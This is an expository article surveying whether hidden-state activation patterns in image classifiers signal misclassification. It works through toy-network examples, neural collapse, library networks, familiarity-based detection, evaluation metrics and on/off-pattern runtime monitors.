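# Hidden-state activation patterns and misclassification in deep neural networks

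## Hidden states, activation patterns and the claim about errors

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last list, with one number per class, gives the answer. The lists in between are the network's hidden states. Researchers record them partly because they hope to learn when to trust an answer. If a network produces certain values on inputs it classifies well, unusual values might indicate an error.

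Whether an input is unlike the training data and whether the network misclassifies it are closely related but separate questions. Most published tests measure how unfamiliar the input is, even when their stated purpose is to catch wrong answers.

### One input through a small network

Each neuron in a layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero: $\text{ReLU}(v) = \max(0, v)$.

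Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes, A and B. Its hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

For the input (2, 1) the three sums are 1, −1 and 2. ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 2). The on/off pattern, as Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, define it, has a 1 for every neuron above zero and a 0 for the rest: here (1, 0, 1). The output layer then computes one score per class,

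$$s_A = 2h_1 + h_3 = 4, \qquad s_B = 2h_2 + h_3 = 2,$$

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Class A gets $e^4/(e^4+e^2) \approx 0.88$ and class B gets 0.12. The network answers A, with a softmax confidence of 0.88.

The on/off pattern discards the size of each activation. The input (3, 1) has the hidden state (2, 0, 3) and a confidence of 0.98, but its pattern is also (1, 0, 1).

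These weights are hand-picked, but in a real network, training finds them. Training starts from random values, then repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error $E$ of the outputs against the labels, and moves all the weights and biases $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the error, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\partial E/\partial\theta$, where $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. In the standard procedure, $E$ is computed only from the outputs and labels, so any regularity in the hidden states is a by-product of getting the labels right.

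A confidence of 0.88 does not mean that an answer has an 88% chance of being right. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The paper also found that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, so confidence is useful for ranking answers even when the value itself is misleading. This makes softmax confidence the baseline for more complex methods. A method that reads hidden states takes more computation, and it has to find errors that softmax confidence misses.

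### Paths, and what "trajectory" can mean

Most networks have many hidden layers. An input produces a hidden state at each one, and the sequence of these states is the input's path. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) writes the path as $\tau(x) = (z_1(x), \dots, z_L(x))$, where $z_l(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$. The toy network has only one hidden layer, so each input's path is a single point. If we add a second hidden layer with two neurons that compute $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(h_3 - 1)$, the path of (2, 1) becomes (1, 0, 2) followed by (1, 1).

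In real networks, hidden states from successive layers often have different numbers of coordinates, so one can't be subtracted from the other. *Representation Trajectories Matters* therefore computes the step $u_l(x) = z_{l+1}(x) - z_l(x)$ only within stages of the network, and uses a fixed random projection to compare states across stages.

Many authors call a path a "trajectory", as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) does. Others use the same word for how activations change while the network trains. *ProjectionPathExplorer* (2020) draws trajectories of this sort, and *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) follows the hidden neurons of a small digit classifier over 300 epochs (passes through the training data). In the toy network, if a training step moves the first neuron's weight on $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1, the hidden state of (2, 1)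 shifts from (1, 0, 2) to (1.2, 0, 2), although the input and the layer are the same. A path runs through several layers of one finished network, whereas a training trajectory runs through many versions of the network and can stay at one layer. Evidence about training trajectories therefore does not bear directly on whether a finished network's path reveals a mistake.

The confusion can occur inside a single paper. *Coloring the Black Box* (Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2019) uses "trajectory" for movement through the layers, movement during training, and the movement of one image's activations while an attacker alters the image. In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), a trajectory is a list of scores, one per layer, not a list of hidden states. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023)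 has the clearest labels, "inter-layer" and "inter-epoch" evolution.

### The claim and what would refute it

The claim, stated loosely, is that networks make mistakes where their activations look unusual. Pardo and colleagues concluded this from two-dimensional maps of hidden states, and Cheng and colleagues built a monitor that treats an on/off pattern unseen in training as a warning. The loose version combines three claims, each of which could be false even if the others were true.

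One claim is that familiar inputs produce characteristic activations. This has to hold for new inputs from the same source as the training data, since the training inputs trivially match the activations recorded from them. The claim also has to specify how much an activation pattern can differ from the recorded ones and still count as familiar. A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible on/off patterns, so an ordinary new input may well produce one that has not occurred before. It would count against the claim if, under every reasonable measure, new inputs from the training source produced activations as far from the recorded ones as inputs from other sources do.

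Another claim is that an input's path relates to its class. This is partly true by construction, because the output layer computes the *predicted* class from the last hidden state alone. The claim is more interesting for earlier layers and for the *true* class, which the network can get wrong. If early hidden states predicted the class no better than guessing, that would count against the claim. If the rest of the path added no information about the class beyond the last hidden state, the relation would still exist, but the rest of the path would be redundant.

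The last claim is that errors accompany departures, where a departure is the distance, by some stated measure, between an input's activations and typical ones. The fair test uses misclassified inputs from the ordinary test set and a departure score built without examples of errors. If wrong answers have the same distribution of scores as right ones, the claim fails for that measure. If the score finds only errors that softmax confidence already finds, the claim holds but has little practical use. Training a predictor on answers labelled right and wrong is a different test, because the predictor may succeed by learning a pattern in the hidden states that is associated with errors but isn't necessarily a departure from typical activations.

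### Four kinds of input

Suppose all the toy network's training inputs had both coordinates between 0 and 3. Four cases then cover most of the inputs a detector might receive.

| Kind of input | Measurements | Hidden state | Answer | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classified correctly | (2, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | A | A |
| Ordinary, misclassified | (2, 1), from a different object | (1, 0, 2) | A | B |
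| Out-of-distribution | (20, 19) | (1, 0, 38) | A | A |
| Adversarial | (1.1, 1.0), altered to (1.0, 1.1) | (0, 0.1, 1.1) | B | A |

The misclassified object has exactly the same hidden state as the correctly classified one, so no function of the hidden state can separate them. Real inputs rarely have identical hidden states, but the same problem applies to any error whose hidden state lies among typical activations.

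The input (20, 19) shows the opposite problem. The network classifies it correctly, but a distance measure will flag it because its third hidden value, 38, is far outside anything the training inputs could produce. Its on/off pattern is the familiar (1, 0, 1). Its confidence is 0.88, the same as for (2, 1), because $h_3$ adds equally to both class scores and cancels out. The distance measure therefore gives a different result from the pattern and confidence checks, even though all three are working as intended.

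An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. Pardo and colleagues describe it as a small change to the input that produces very different activations and a badly wrong answer. But the new activations need not be unusual. In the table, the altered object ends up with a hidden state that a genuine class-B object could have, so a detector that looks for unusual states would not flag it. Whether attacks on large networks leave traces at some layer is an empirical question. Papers also disagree about whether adversarial inputs count as out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel left them to separate work, whereas *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes crafted attacks among its out-of-distribution samples.

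Out-of-distribution inputs differ in whether a classifier can get them right. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the example of a classifier that sorts apes from bears. The right answer for a breed of ape that was missing from the training data is still "ape", and the network may well give it. Any answer for a house number is a mistake, because neither class fits. They complain that the stated goal of most work on out-of-distribution detection is to catch a classifier's failures, but the methods are scored against an "outlier" label, which ignores whether the classifier was right. The complaint seems fair, and it applies to a large part of the literature on hidden states.

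An unfamiliar input can also have familiar activations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs, because it did not need them to tell cats from trucks. The hidden states of dogs therefore overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a standard distance measure separated dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) provides similar evidence from a different kind of score. It treats misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs as two forms of outlier, but reports that "knowledge uncertainty", a score meant to rise where training data were lacking, did much worse than other scores at finding misclassifications.

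### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives ten predictions a departure score, higher meaning further from typical activations.

| Prediction | Departure score | Source of input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9.1 | other | right |
| b | 8.4 | other | wrong |
| c | 7.7 | training source | wrong |
| d | 6.0 | other | right |
| e | 5.2 | training source | right |
| f | 4.5 | training source | right |
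| g | 3.8 | training source | right |
| h | 2.9 | training source | wrong |
| i | 2.0 | training source | right |
| j | 1.1 | training source | right |

A detector that flags every score of 6.0 or more flags a, b, c and d. Two of these four are errors, so its *precision*, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, is 50%. Its *recall*, the share of wrong predictions that it flags, is two out of three. Low recall means that many errors happen without a departure, while low precision means that many departures occur in correct predictions.

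Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. Random flagging would score 30% on this table, because 30% of the answers are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) that erred on about 5% of its test images. Precision averaged over thresholds was 43% for softmax confidence, against 5% for guessing. Precision also depends on which group researchers call positive. Jaeger and colleagues count right answers as positive, so their precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, which is five out of six in this table.

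The *AUROC* needs no threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one wrong and one right prediction, in which the wrong one has the higher score. Three wrong and seven right predictions make 21 pairs. Prediction b scores higher than six of the right predictions, c higher than six and h higher than two, so the AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. The same scores can be used to detect inputs from another source. Those inputs, a, b and d, score higher than the ordinary ones in 20 of 21 pairs, an AUROC of 0.95. If a paper reported only the 0.95, readers could not tell that this excellent detector of unfamiliar inputs is a mediocre detector of errors. The AUROC for the dogs of Li and colleagues was 0.537.

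*FPR95* fixes the threshold so that the detector handles 95% of one group correctly, and reports its error rate on the other group. With three errors in the table, catching 95% means catching all three, so the threshold must drop to 2.9, and the detector then wrongly flags five of the seven right answers, or 71%. Many papers reverse the groups. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) sets the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs and reports the share of out-of-distribution inputs that are also accepted. *Average of Pruning* (2023) replaces the out-of-distribution inputs with misclassified ones when the goal is to detect errors. In the table, this means accepting all seven right answers. Because one of them, a, has the highest score of all, the detector also accepts every error, and FPR95 is 100%. An FPR95 is therefore nearly impossible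 to interpret unless the paper states which group is which.

*AURC* also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. To calculate it, we accept predictions one at a time, starting with the lowest departure score, and after each step record the error rate among those accepted so far. The error rates here are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 3/10, and their mean, the AURC, is 0.198. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) gives this finite-sample formula. Lower values are better. With these three errors, a perfect ranking would score 0.065 and a random one would average 0.30.

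Prediction h alone contributes 72% of the 0.198. It is wrong but looks ordinary, so it enters third and raises every error rate from that point on. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticize AURC for giving too much weight to this kind of error, which the detector rates as trustworthy. They also criticize AUROC because it ignores how many errors the classifier makes.

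That second fault has already misled people. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, an add-on trained to estimate the probability of the true class, with softmax confidence averaged over 50 runs with random neurons switched off. ConfidNet had the better AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC on both datasets, for instance 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100 (lower is better).

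In one case from the same benchmark, whether a departure score or softmax confidence did better depended on the kind of failure to be caught. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a distance score computed from hidden states had an AURC of 0.021 on ordinary test images, worse than the 0.014 of softmax confidence. When the failures to catch were images from the unfamiliar classes of CIFAR-10, the distance score did better, with 0.219 against 0.238.

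## What activations look like for familiar inputs

In a trained classifier, inputs of the same class tend to have similar hidden states in the late layers. Training produces this similarity as a by-product because all inputs share one output layer.

### Why training groups inputs by class

Most classifiers minimize the cross-entropy loss during training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the network even after it classifies every training input correctly.

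The toy network with classes A and B shows the direction of the change. Its output weights are $w_A = (2, 0, 1)$ and $w_B = (0, 2, 1)$. If training could move the last hidden state of a class-A input freely, the loss would fall fastest in the direction

$$p_B\,(w_A - w_B) = p_B\,(2, -2, 0),$$

where $p_B$ is the probability that the network still gives to B. All class-A inputs move in this same direction, and the least confident ones move most. The state (1, 0, 2) has a $p_B$ of 0.12 and the state (2, 0, 3) has 0.02, so the former moves more than six times as far per step and tends to catch up. Class-B inputs move the opposite way. The direction depends only on the label. A photograph of a dog with the label "cat" moves toward the cats.

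The third hidden value receives no push, so nothing so far makes class-A inputs agree on it. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, list about a dozen theoretical papers that derive a more complete grouping from simplified models. Some of these papers treat the hidden states as free variables, as the calculation above does, and some rely on weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. All the proofs concern training inputs. Hui and colleagues also point out that a network could make the same decisions without grouping its hidden states, so accuracy alone does not require the grouping.

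### Neural collapse

The extreme form of this grouping has a name, *neural collapse*, from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets, 480 networks in all, and kept going long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Four things happened in the last hidden layer and the output layer:

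- The hidden states of each class shrank toward their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two of them approached $-1/(C-1)$, which is −1 for two classes and −1/9 for ten.
- The output weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer became the class whose mean was nearest to the hidden state.

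To measure the shrinking, they compare the spread within classes to the spread between class means. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the hidden state of training image $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean of that class and $\mu_G$ the overall mean. The two spreads are

$$\Sigma_W = \underset{i,c}{\text{Ave}}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \underset{c}{\text{Ave}}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top,$$

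and the measure is $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for an ordinary inverse where none exists. With a single neuron, this is just a ratio of variances. Suppose two class-A images give activations of 5 and 7, and two class-B images give 1 and 3. The class means are 6 and 2, the variance within classes is 1 and the variance between them is 4, so the measure is (1/4)/2 = 0.125. If further training brings the activations to 5.9, 6.1, 1.9 and 2.1, it drops to 0.00125.

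Papyan and colleagues found that the measure kept falling well after training accuracy had reached its maximum. But *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the characteristics of collapse appear before that point and then strengthen gradually, so a network whose training stops earlier will also have some of the grouping.

Papyan and colleagues found that the nearest-mean rule and the network disagreed less and less on test images as training went on. A misclassified test image therefore usually has a last hidden state that is nearest to the mean of the wrong class. That state may lie close to the wrong mean or far out between several means, and a distance score can detect the error only in the latter case.

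Papyan and colleagues also say that the late phase of training improves accuracy on new images. Test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and network, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. One ImageNet network fell from 65.0% to 62.4%, so tighter grouping of the training images evidently doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes on new ones.

### The grouping is weaker on new inputs

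A detector has to work on inputs the network has not seen. Hui and colleagues therefore distinguish collapse on the training set from collapse on new inputs. In the first, all training inputs of a class converge to a single point. For new inputs, *strong* test collapse means every input converges to the point of its most probable true class. This can't happen in practice, because the network would then be the best possible classifier even if it were trained on only ten examples. *Weak* test collapse means every new input converges to the point of some class, possibly the wrong one.

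Weak test collapse would make it impossible to detect errors from departures in the last hidden layer, because every misclassified input would have the same last hidden state as correctly classified inputs, like the misclassified object in the toy network. Any signal about errors in that layer therefore depends on the collapse being incomplete.

Hui and colleagues trained networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. They then compared the within-class variance of training and test images, each divided by the variance between class means. For a ResNet18 (a common 18-layer image network) on CIFAR-10, the training variance appeared to converge to zero, while the test variance levelled off well above it. Test variance did not become negligible in any setting, and even training variance stayed clearly above zero in a few, such as a VGG network on CIFAR-10.

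As Hui and colleagues raised the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the variance of the activations fell for test images and rose for training images. They warn that they measured this at a finite training time, and that the training variance might go to zero for every dataset size if training went on forever. Still, the result implies that activations recorded on training images give a biased picture of what is typical. A threshold that barely includes the training images will flag many ordinary new ones, so it's safer to set thresholds on held-out images.

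Collapse also discards information. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects, and collapses completely. All the classes in each group then share one point, so a classifier using this layer can get at most 20% right on the original ten classes. Hui and colleagues trained networks on coarse labels of this kind and then retrained them on the finer classes, and the networks with more collapse did worse. The overlap between dogs and cats that Li and colleagues found is another example of this loss.

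All of this concerns the last hidden layer. In a preliminary test on 1,000 handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found less collapse in earlier layers, with the least in the first layer.

### Lee's library network

Neural collapse describes averages. A more direct way to test whether familiar inputs leave recognisable patterns is to store those patterns and look up the patterns of new inputs among them. Lee (2019) did this for several layers of two image classifiers in *Library network, a possible path to explainable neural networks*.

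Each layer's library starts empty. Lee feeds in the training images one by one, scales each hidden state to length 1, and computes its cosine similarity to every state already there. If the highest similarity is below a threshold $\theta$, the hidden state is novel and Lee adds it to the library. With the toy network and $\theta = 0.9$, the state (1, 0, 2) is added first. The state (2, 0, 3) has a similarity of 0.99 to it, so it is not added. The state (0, 1, 2), which the input (1, 2) produces, has a similarity of 0.80 to (1, 0, 2), so it is added.

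A further pass through the training images links each stored state $n$ to each class $m$ with a weight

$$W_{mn} = \sum_k g(s_{nk})\,O_{mk}, \qquad g(s) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1-s}{0.01}\right),$$

where $s_{nk}$ is the similarity between stored state $n$ and the hidden state of training image $k$, and $O_{mk}$ is 1 if the network's answer for that image was $m$ and −1 otherwise. The function $g$ falls off steeply, from 1 at a similarity of 1 to 0.37 at 0.99 and 0.007 at 0.95. The weights of a stored state therefore reflect only those training images whose hidden states point in almost the same direction.

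For a new image, Lee takes the most similar stored states (three for the digit classifier, eight for the other), multiplies each state's weight by its similarity, and adds up the results for each class. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

The library predicts the network's answer, and Lee never trains or scores it on true labels. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 9 and the library also gives 9, that counts as a success. A good score means that a layer's hidden states already indicate what the network will answer, but not necessarily whether that answer is right.

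Lee's digit classifier, trained on MNIST, had two convolutional layers (which apply small filters across the image) followed by two fully connected ones. At the same threshold, earlier layers needed larger libraries, so their hidden states were more varied. Predictions of the network's answer were more accurate with later layers and higher thresholds, and accuracy rose sharply when Lee counted a prediction as correct if the network's answer was among the library's top three. The mix-ups were between digits that look alike. The convolutional layers had trouble with nines, but this largely went away in the first fully connected layer. Some confusion of 4 with 9 remained in all the layers.

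On CIFAR-10, Lee used a 44-layer ResNet and built libraries for five of its blocks. Predictions were less accurate than on MNIST but still reliable by Lee's account. The progression seen on MNIST disappeared, and the most uniform hidden states came from the first composite block rather than the last. Lee also had to use very different thresholds, between 0.18 and 0.34 for the first convolutional layer and between 0.80 and 0.94 for the fully connected layer. A similarity of 0.5 would be high in the first convolutional layer but a sign of novelty in the fully connected layer, so a detector that uses several layers needs a separate scale for each. A follow-up, *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models* (2022), replaced the libraries with self-organising maps, a clustering method, and again found a finite set of hidden patterns that correlated with the network's predictions.

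Cosine similarity also ignores the magnitude of a hidden state. The toy network's out-of-distribution input (20, 19) has the hidden state (1, 0, 38), whose similarity to the stored (1, 0, 2) is 0.91, so the input passes as familiar at $\theta = 0.9$.

Lee's last experiment compares the layers. The libraries mostly gave consistent predictions on normal images, so Lee suspected that they would disagree on manipulated ones. For each image, Lee converted every layer's class totals into probabilities and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of layers. On 200 normal and 200 adversarial MNIST images, the two groups had clearly separate agreement scores. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling adversarial from normal images was generally above 0.7. The standard attack targeted only the classifier, so an attacker who also tried to keep the layers consistent might be harder to detect. Lee proposes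 that low agreement could also flag inputs from novel domains, but did not test those inputs or ordinary misclassified images.

### Class-specific neurons and connections

The grouping also shows up in single neurons. In *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*, Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues (2019) recorded each neuron's activations on correctly classified training inputs, separately for each class. In two layers of a digit classifier, with 1,024 and 128 units, most units were active for at most three of the ten digits. One neuron had widely varying activations for one digit and almost none for four others. The distributions often weren't bell-shaped, which matters for detectors that assume they are.

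Meegahapola and colleagues reason that an activation far outside the usual range for the predicted class should make the prediction less trustworthy. They illustrate the idea with four test images. For three of them, the softmax answer was wrong, but at least one hidden-layer score favoured the true class. However, their table lists identical scores for a handwritten 6 and a photograph of a dog, so these examples are weak evidence.

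A class-specific pattern could in principle come from the network's architecture or from the images themselves, rather than from anything the network learned. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) is unusual in controlling for this. It compares normally trained networks with untrained networks and with networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but doing so does not help it classify new images.

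They analyze individual connections between neurons. They multiply each activation by the weight on its connection, giving $N_{ij} = w_{ij}a_j$, and call the connection *significant* for an input if $|N_{ij}| > n\sum_k N_{ik}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. For each class, they record the share of images on which each connection is significant, then compare classes using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is 1.76 for a connection that is significant for 90% of one class's images and 10% of another's, but only 0.02 if the shares are 50% and 40%.

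The table gives the mean divergence between classes. ImageNet-R contains stylised versions of ImageNet classes, such as cartoons and toys. TinyImageNet contains photographs of most of the CIFAR-10 classes, taken from a different source.

| Network and images | Untrained | Random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 0.0081 | 0.0115 | 0.3650 |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet-R | 0.0260 | 0.0058 | 0.0635 |
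| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.0086 | not trained | 0.2271 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet-R | 0.0031 | not trained | 0.0776 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 0.0000 | not trained | 0.1211 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-R | 0.0000 | not trained | 0.0335 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.0121 | 0.0119 | 0.2822 |
| Small AlexNet, TinyImageNet | 0.0138 | 0.0119 | 0.1164 |

In InceptionV3, learning the true labels raised the divergence 45-fold, while learning random labels barely changed it. The normally trained network's divergence on the stylised images was less than a fifth of its divergence on ordinary images. The other networks showed the same pattern wherever Khaitan and Banerjee ran the comparison.

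There is reason for caution here because InceptionV3 and ResNet50 have only one fully connected layer, the output layer, where each neuron is a class score. A classifier that gets new images right must give different scores for different classes, so accuracy alone would produce some divergence there. The second-to-last layer of the small AlexNet is a better test of hidden states. Its result is weaker but in the same direction, at 0.0208 untrained, 0.0184 with random labels and 0.1228 with true labels.

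The definition of significance is also odd because, as printed, it counts every connection into a neuron as significant when the products have a negative sum, since any absolute value is larger than a negative number. When the sum is clearly positive, it counts almost none. In the toy network, the state (1, 0, 2) contributes products of 2, 0 and 2 to the score for class A. Their sum is 4 and the threshold is 12, so no connection counts as significant, although two of them supply the entire score. The measure may therefore record little more than the sign of each neuron's sum, which would make it close to an on/off pattern.

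The random-label control also has a weakness. For the networks they trained themselves, Khaitan and Banerjee analysed the version with the highest validation accuracy. With random labels, validation accuracy stays around chance throughout training, so the version they analysed could have come from before the network had memorised much.

Their text and tables conflict on whether training lowers class entropy, a measure that is zero when a connection is significant for all or none of a class's images. They expected it to fall as each class settled on consistent connections, and they write that training brings "a marked decrease in the entropy of the classes". In their results table, however, it rises from 0.0426 to 0.2993 in InceptionV3 and from 0.0342 to 0.4582 in ResNet50. If the table is right, training makes classes more different from each other but makes the images within each class less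 uniform by this measure. Similarly, the ImageNet-R caption describes entropy as much higher on the stylised images, but for InceptionV3 it is lower, at 0.2646.

Khaitan and Banerjee also tried measures without the significance rule, and none behaved consistently. One was the energy distance, which compares two groups of activations by the distances between their members. Between classes, it was 13.6 for the untrained InceptionV3, 29.6 for the model trained on random labels and 15.7 for the model trained on true labels. In ResNet50, it fell with training from 21.1 to 13.7. This fall need not contradict neural collapse, because these are raw distances and the collapse measure is a ratio. Dividing the distance between classes by the distance within them gives a ratio that rises with training in ResNet50 and ViT-B/32, but not in InceptionV3. By another measure, which compared softmax outputs,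 the trained InceptionV3 varied slightly more within classes than between them. That is hard to believe of a working classifier, so the comparison itself may be flawed.

### Does the signature mark a class or familiarity?

An activation pattern can identify an input's class without showing whether the input is familiar. Khaitan and Banerjee found that stylised images of a class were much closer to ordinary images of that class than ordinary images of different classes were to each other. A cartoon penguin, for example, is unfamiliar to the network but produces largely the same pattern as an ordinary image of a penguin.

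How strongly an input activates the learned features may be a better indicator of familiarity. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) tried to explain why simply using the highest class score before softmax is about as good at spotting objects of new classes as far more elaborate methods. They propose that this score drops because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects anything new. Suppose a layer has neurons for wheels, wings and fur. A teapot activates none of them strongly, so every class score is low, even though no neuron responds to the spout.

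A network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was tested on all ten. On average, images of the known classes had about 10 features with activations above 1, and images of the new classes had about 6. In a two-dimensional map, the known classes formed separate clusters, while the new ones mostly filled the space in the middle. This differs from ordinary data, where outliers tend to lie beyond the edge of the cloud.

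Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing activations belonged to the objects or to their backgrounds. They trained another classifier on eight kinds of object and blurred the object in each test photograph, leaving the background sharp. Features that weakened under blurring must depend at least partly on the object. They then examined 857 images of seven new kinds of object. In the image with the lowest top score, object features that normally raise the score accounted for 6.23 of the drop of about 7.5. Across all the images, these features explained nearly all the variation in the score. But among the highest-scoring images, some new objects activated these features more strongly than typical known objects did, so a familiarity score will miss them.

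Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) traced the weakening through the layers in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They distorted digits and small photographs by rotating them or adding noise, then measured the squared size of $W\phi$, the product of a layer's weights and its incoming hidden state, relative to its value on unaltered images. In the later layers, this ratio shrank steadily as the distortion grew. This happens because the hidden states of training images mostly lie along the few directions that the next layer's weights amplify, while those of distorted images lie partly outside them, and the part outside has little effect. The shrinkage compounds from layer to layer until the biases, which don't depend on the input, dominate the output.

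The network then gives almost the same output for every input. Kang and colleagues found that this output is often close to the best constant guess, which for a classifier means giving each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. In the toy network, a hidden state of (0, 0, 0) gives both classes a score of zero and a probability of 50%. Across eight datasets of images and text, outputs generally moved toward the constant guess as inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data. Softmax confidence also falls as outputs move this way, so a detector based on the size of hidden states may add little to one based on confidence.

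Kang and colleagues claim this tendency only for inputs with many dimensions. They report adversarial inputs as an exception and say they cannot yet characterise when the tendency holds. The opposite happens in the toy network, which has two-dimensional inputs and where (20, 19) produces a much larger hidden state than any training input.

Later work supports the familiarity hypothesis but finds cases it handles badly. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) varied how much unknown images had in common with the training images. For a digit classifier, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than noisy images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, resized images were harder to detect than cropped ones, whose overall structure was disrupted. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes that resemble training classes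 so closely that the network confidently mistakes them for familiar ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a different failure, in which detectors that rely on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose only unusual feature is one the network never learned to represent.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states contain more evidence of novelty than the class scores do. Features that don't help separate the known classes are suppressed by small output weights, but those features may be the ones that distinguish known classes from unknown ones. The paper's detector therefore uses the last hidden state both before and after multiplication by the output weights. Removing either part made detection of unknown classes worse, which is evidence that the last hidden state holds information about unfamiliar inputs that the output discards. Because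 the experiment tested detection of unknown classes, it leaves open whether the same information would reveal mistakes on known ones.

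## Detecting departures from on/off patterns and value ranges

A monitor is a program that runs alongside a trained classifier and warns when an answer looks unreliable. The simplest monitors store either the on/off patterns that familiar inputs produce or the range of values that each neuron takes on those inputs. They raise a warning when a new input's activations fall outside the stored patterns or ranges.

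### Building the on/off monitor

After training, Cheng and colleagues run all the training images through the network again. For each image the network classifies correctly, they record the on/off pattern at one layer near the output, keeping a separate set of patterns for each class. When the network later assigns a new image to class $c$, the monitor raises a warning if the image's pattern is not in the set for $c$.

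Because ordinary new images often produce slightly different patterns, the monitor also accepts patterns close to the recorded ones. The *Hamming distance* between two patterns is the number of positions where they differ. For 101 and 001 it is 1, and for 101 and 011 it is 2. The *comfort zone* $Z_c^\gamma$ contains every pattern within Hamming distance $\gamma$ of a recorded one. $Z_c^0$ holds the recorded patterns alone, and each further step adds their neighbours:

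$$Z_c^{\gamma} = Z_c^{\gamma-1} \cup \{\,p : H(p,p') = 1 \text{ for some } p' \in Z_c^{\gamma-1}\}.$$

Suppose the only recorded pattern is 001. At $\gamma = 1$, the comfort zone also includes the patterns made by flipping one neuron, which are 101, 011 and 000. It therefore covers half of the eight possible patterns. At $\gamma = 2$ only 110 remains outside, so the monitor would hardly ever raise a warning. In a layer of 40 neurons, the comfort zone around a single recorded pattern contains only 41 patterns at $\gamma = 1$ and 821 at $\gamma = 2$, out of about a trillion.

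Cheng and colleagues store these sets in binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram works like a flowchart that checks whether one neuron at a time is on or off and ends at "stored" or "not stored". Branches that would continue identically are merged to save space. A lookup needs at most one check per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds, so a larger $\gamma$ does not lengthen the worst-case lookup. The diagram's size, however, depends on the order in which the neurons are checked. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that finding the best order is an NP-complete problem, so engineers rely on rules of thumb.

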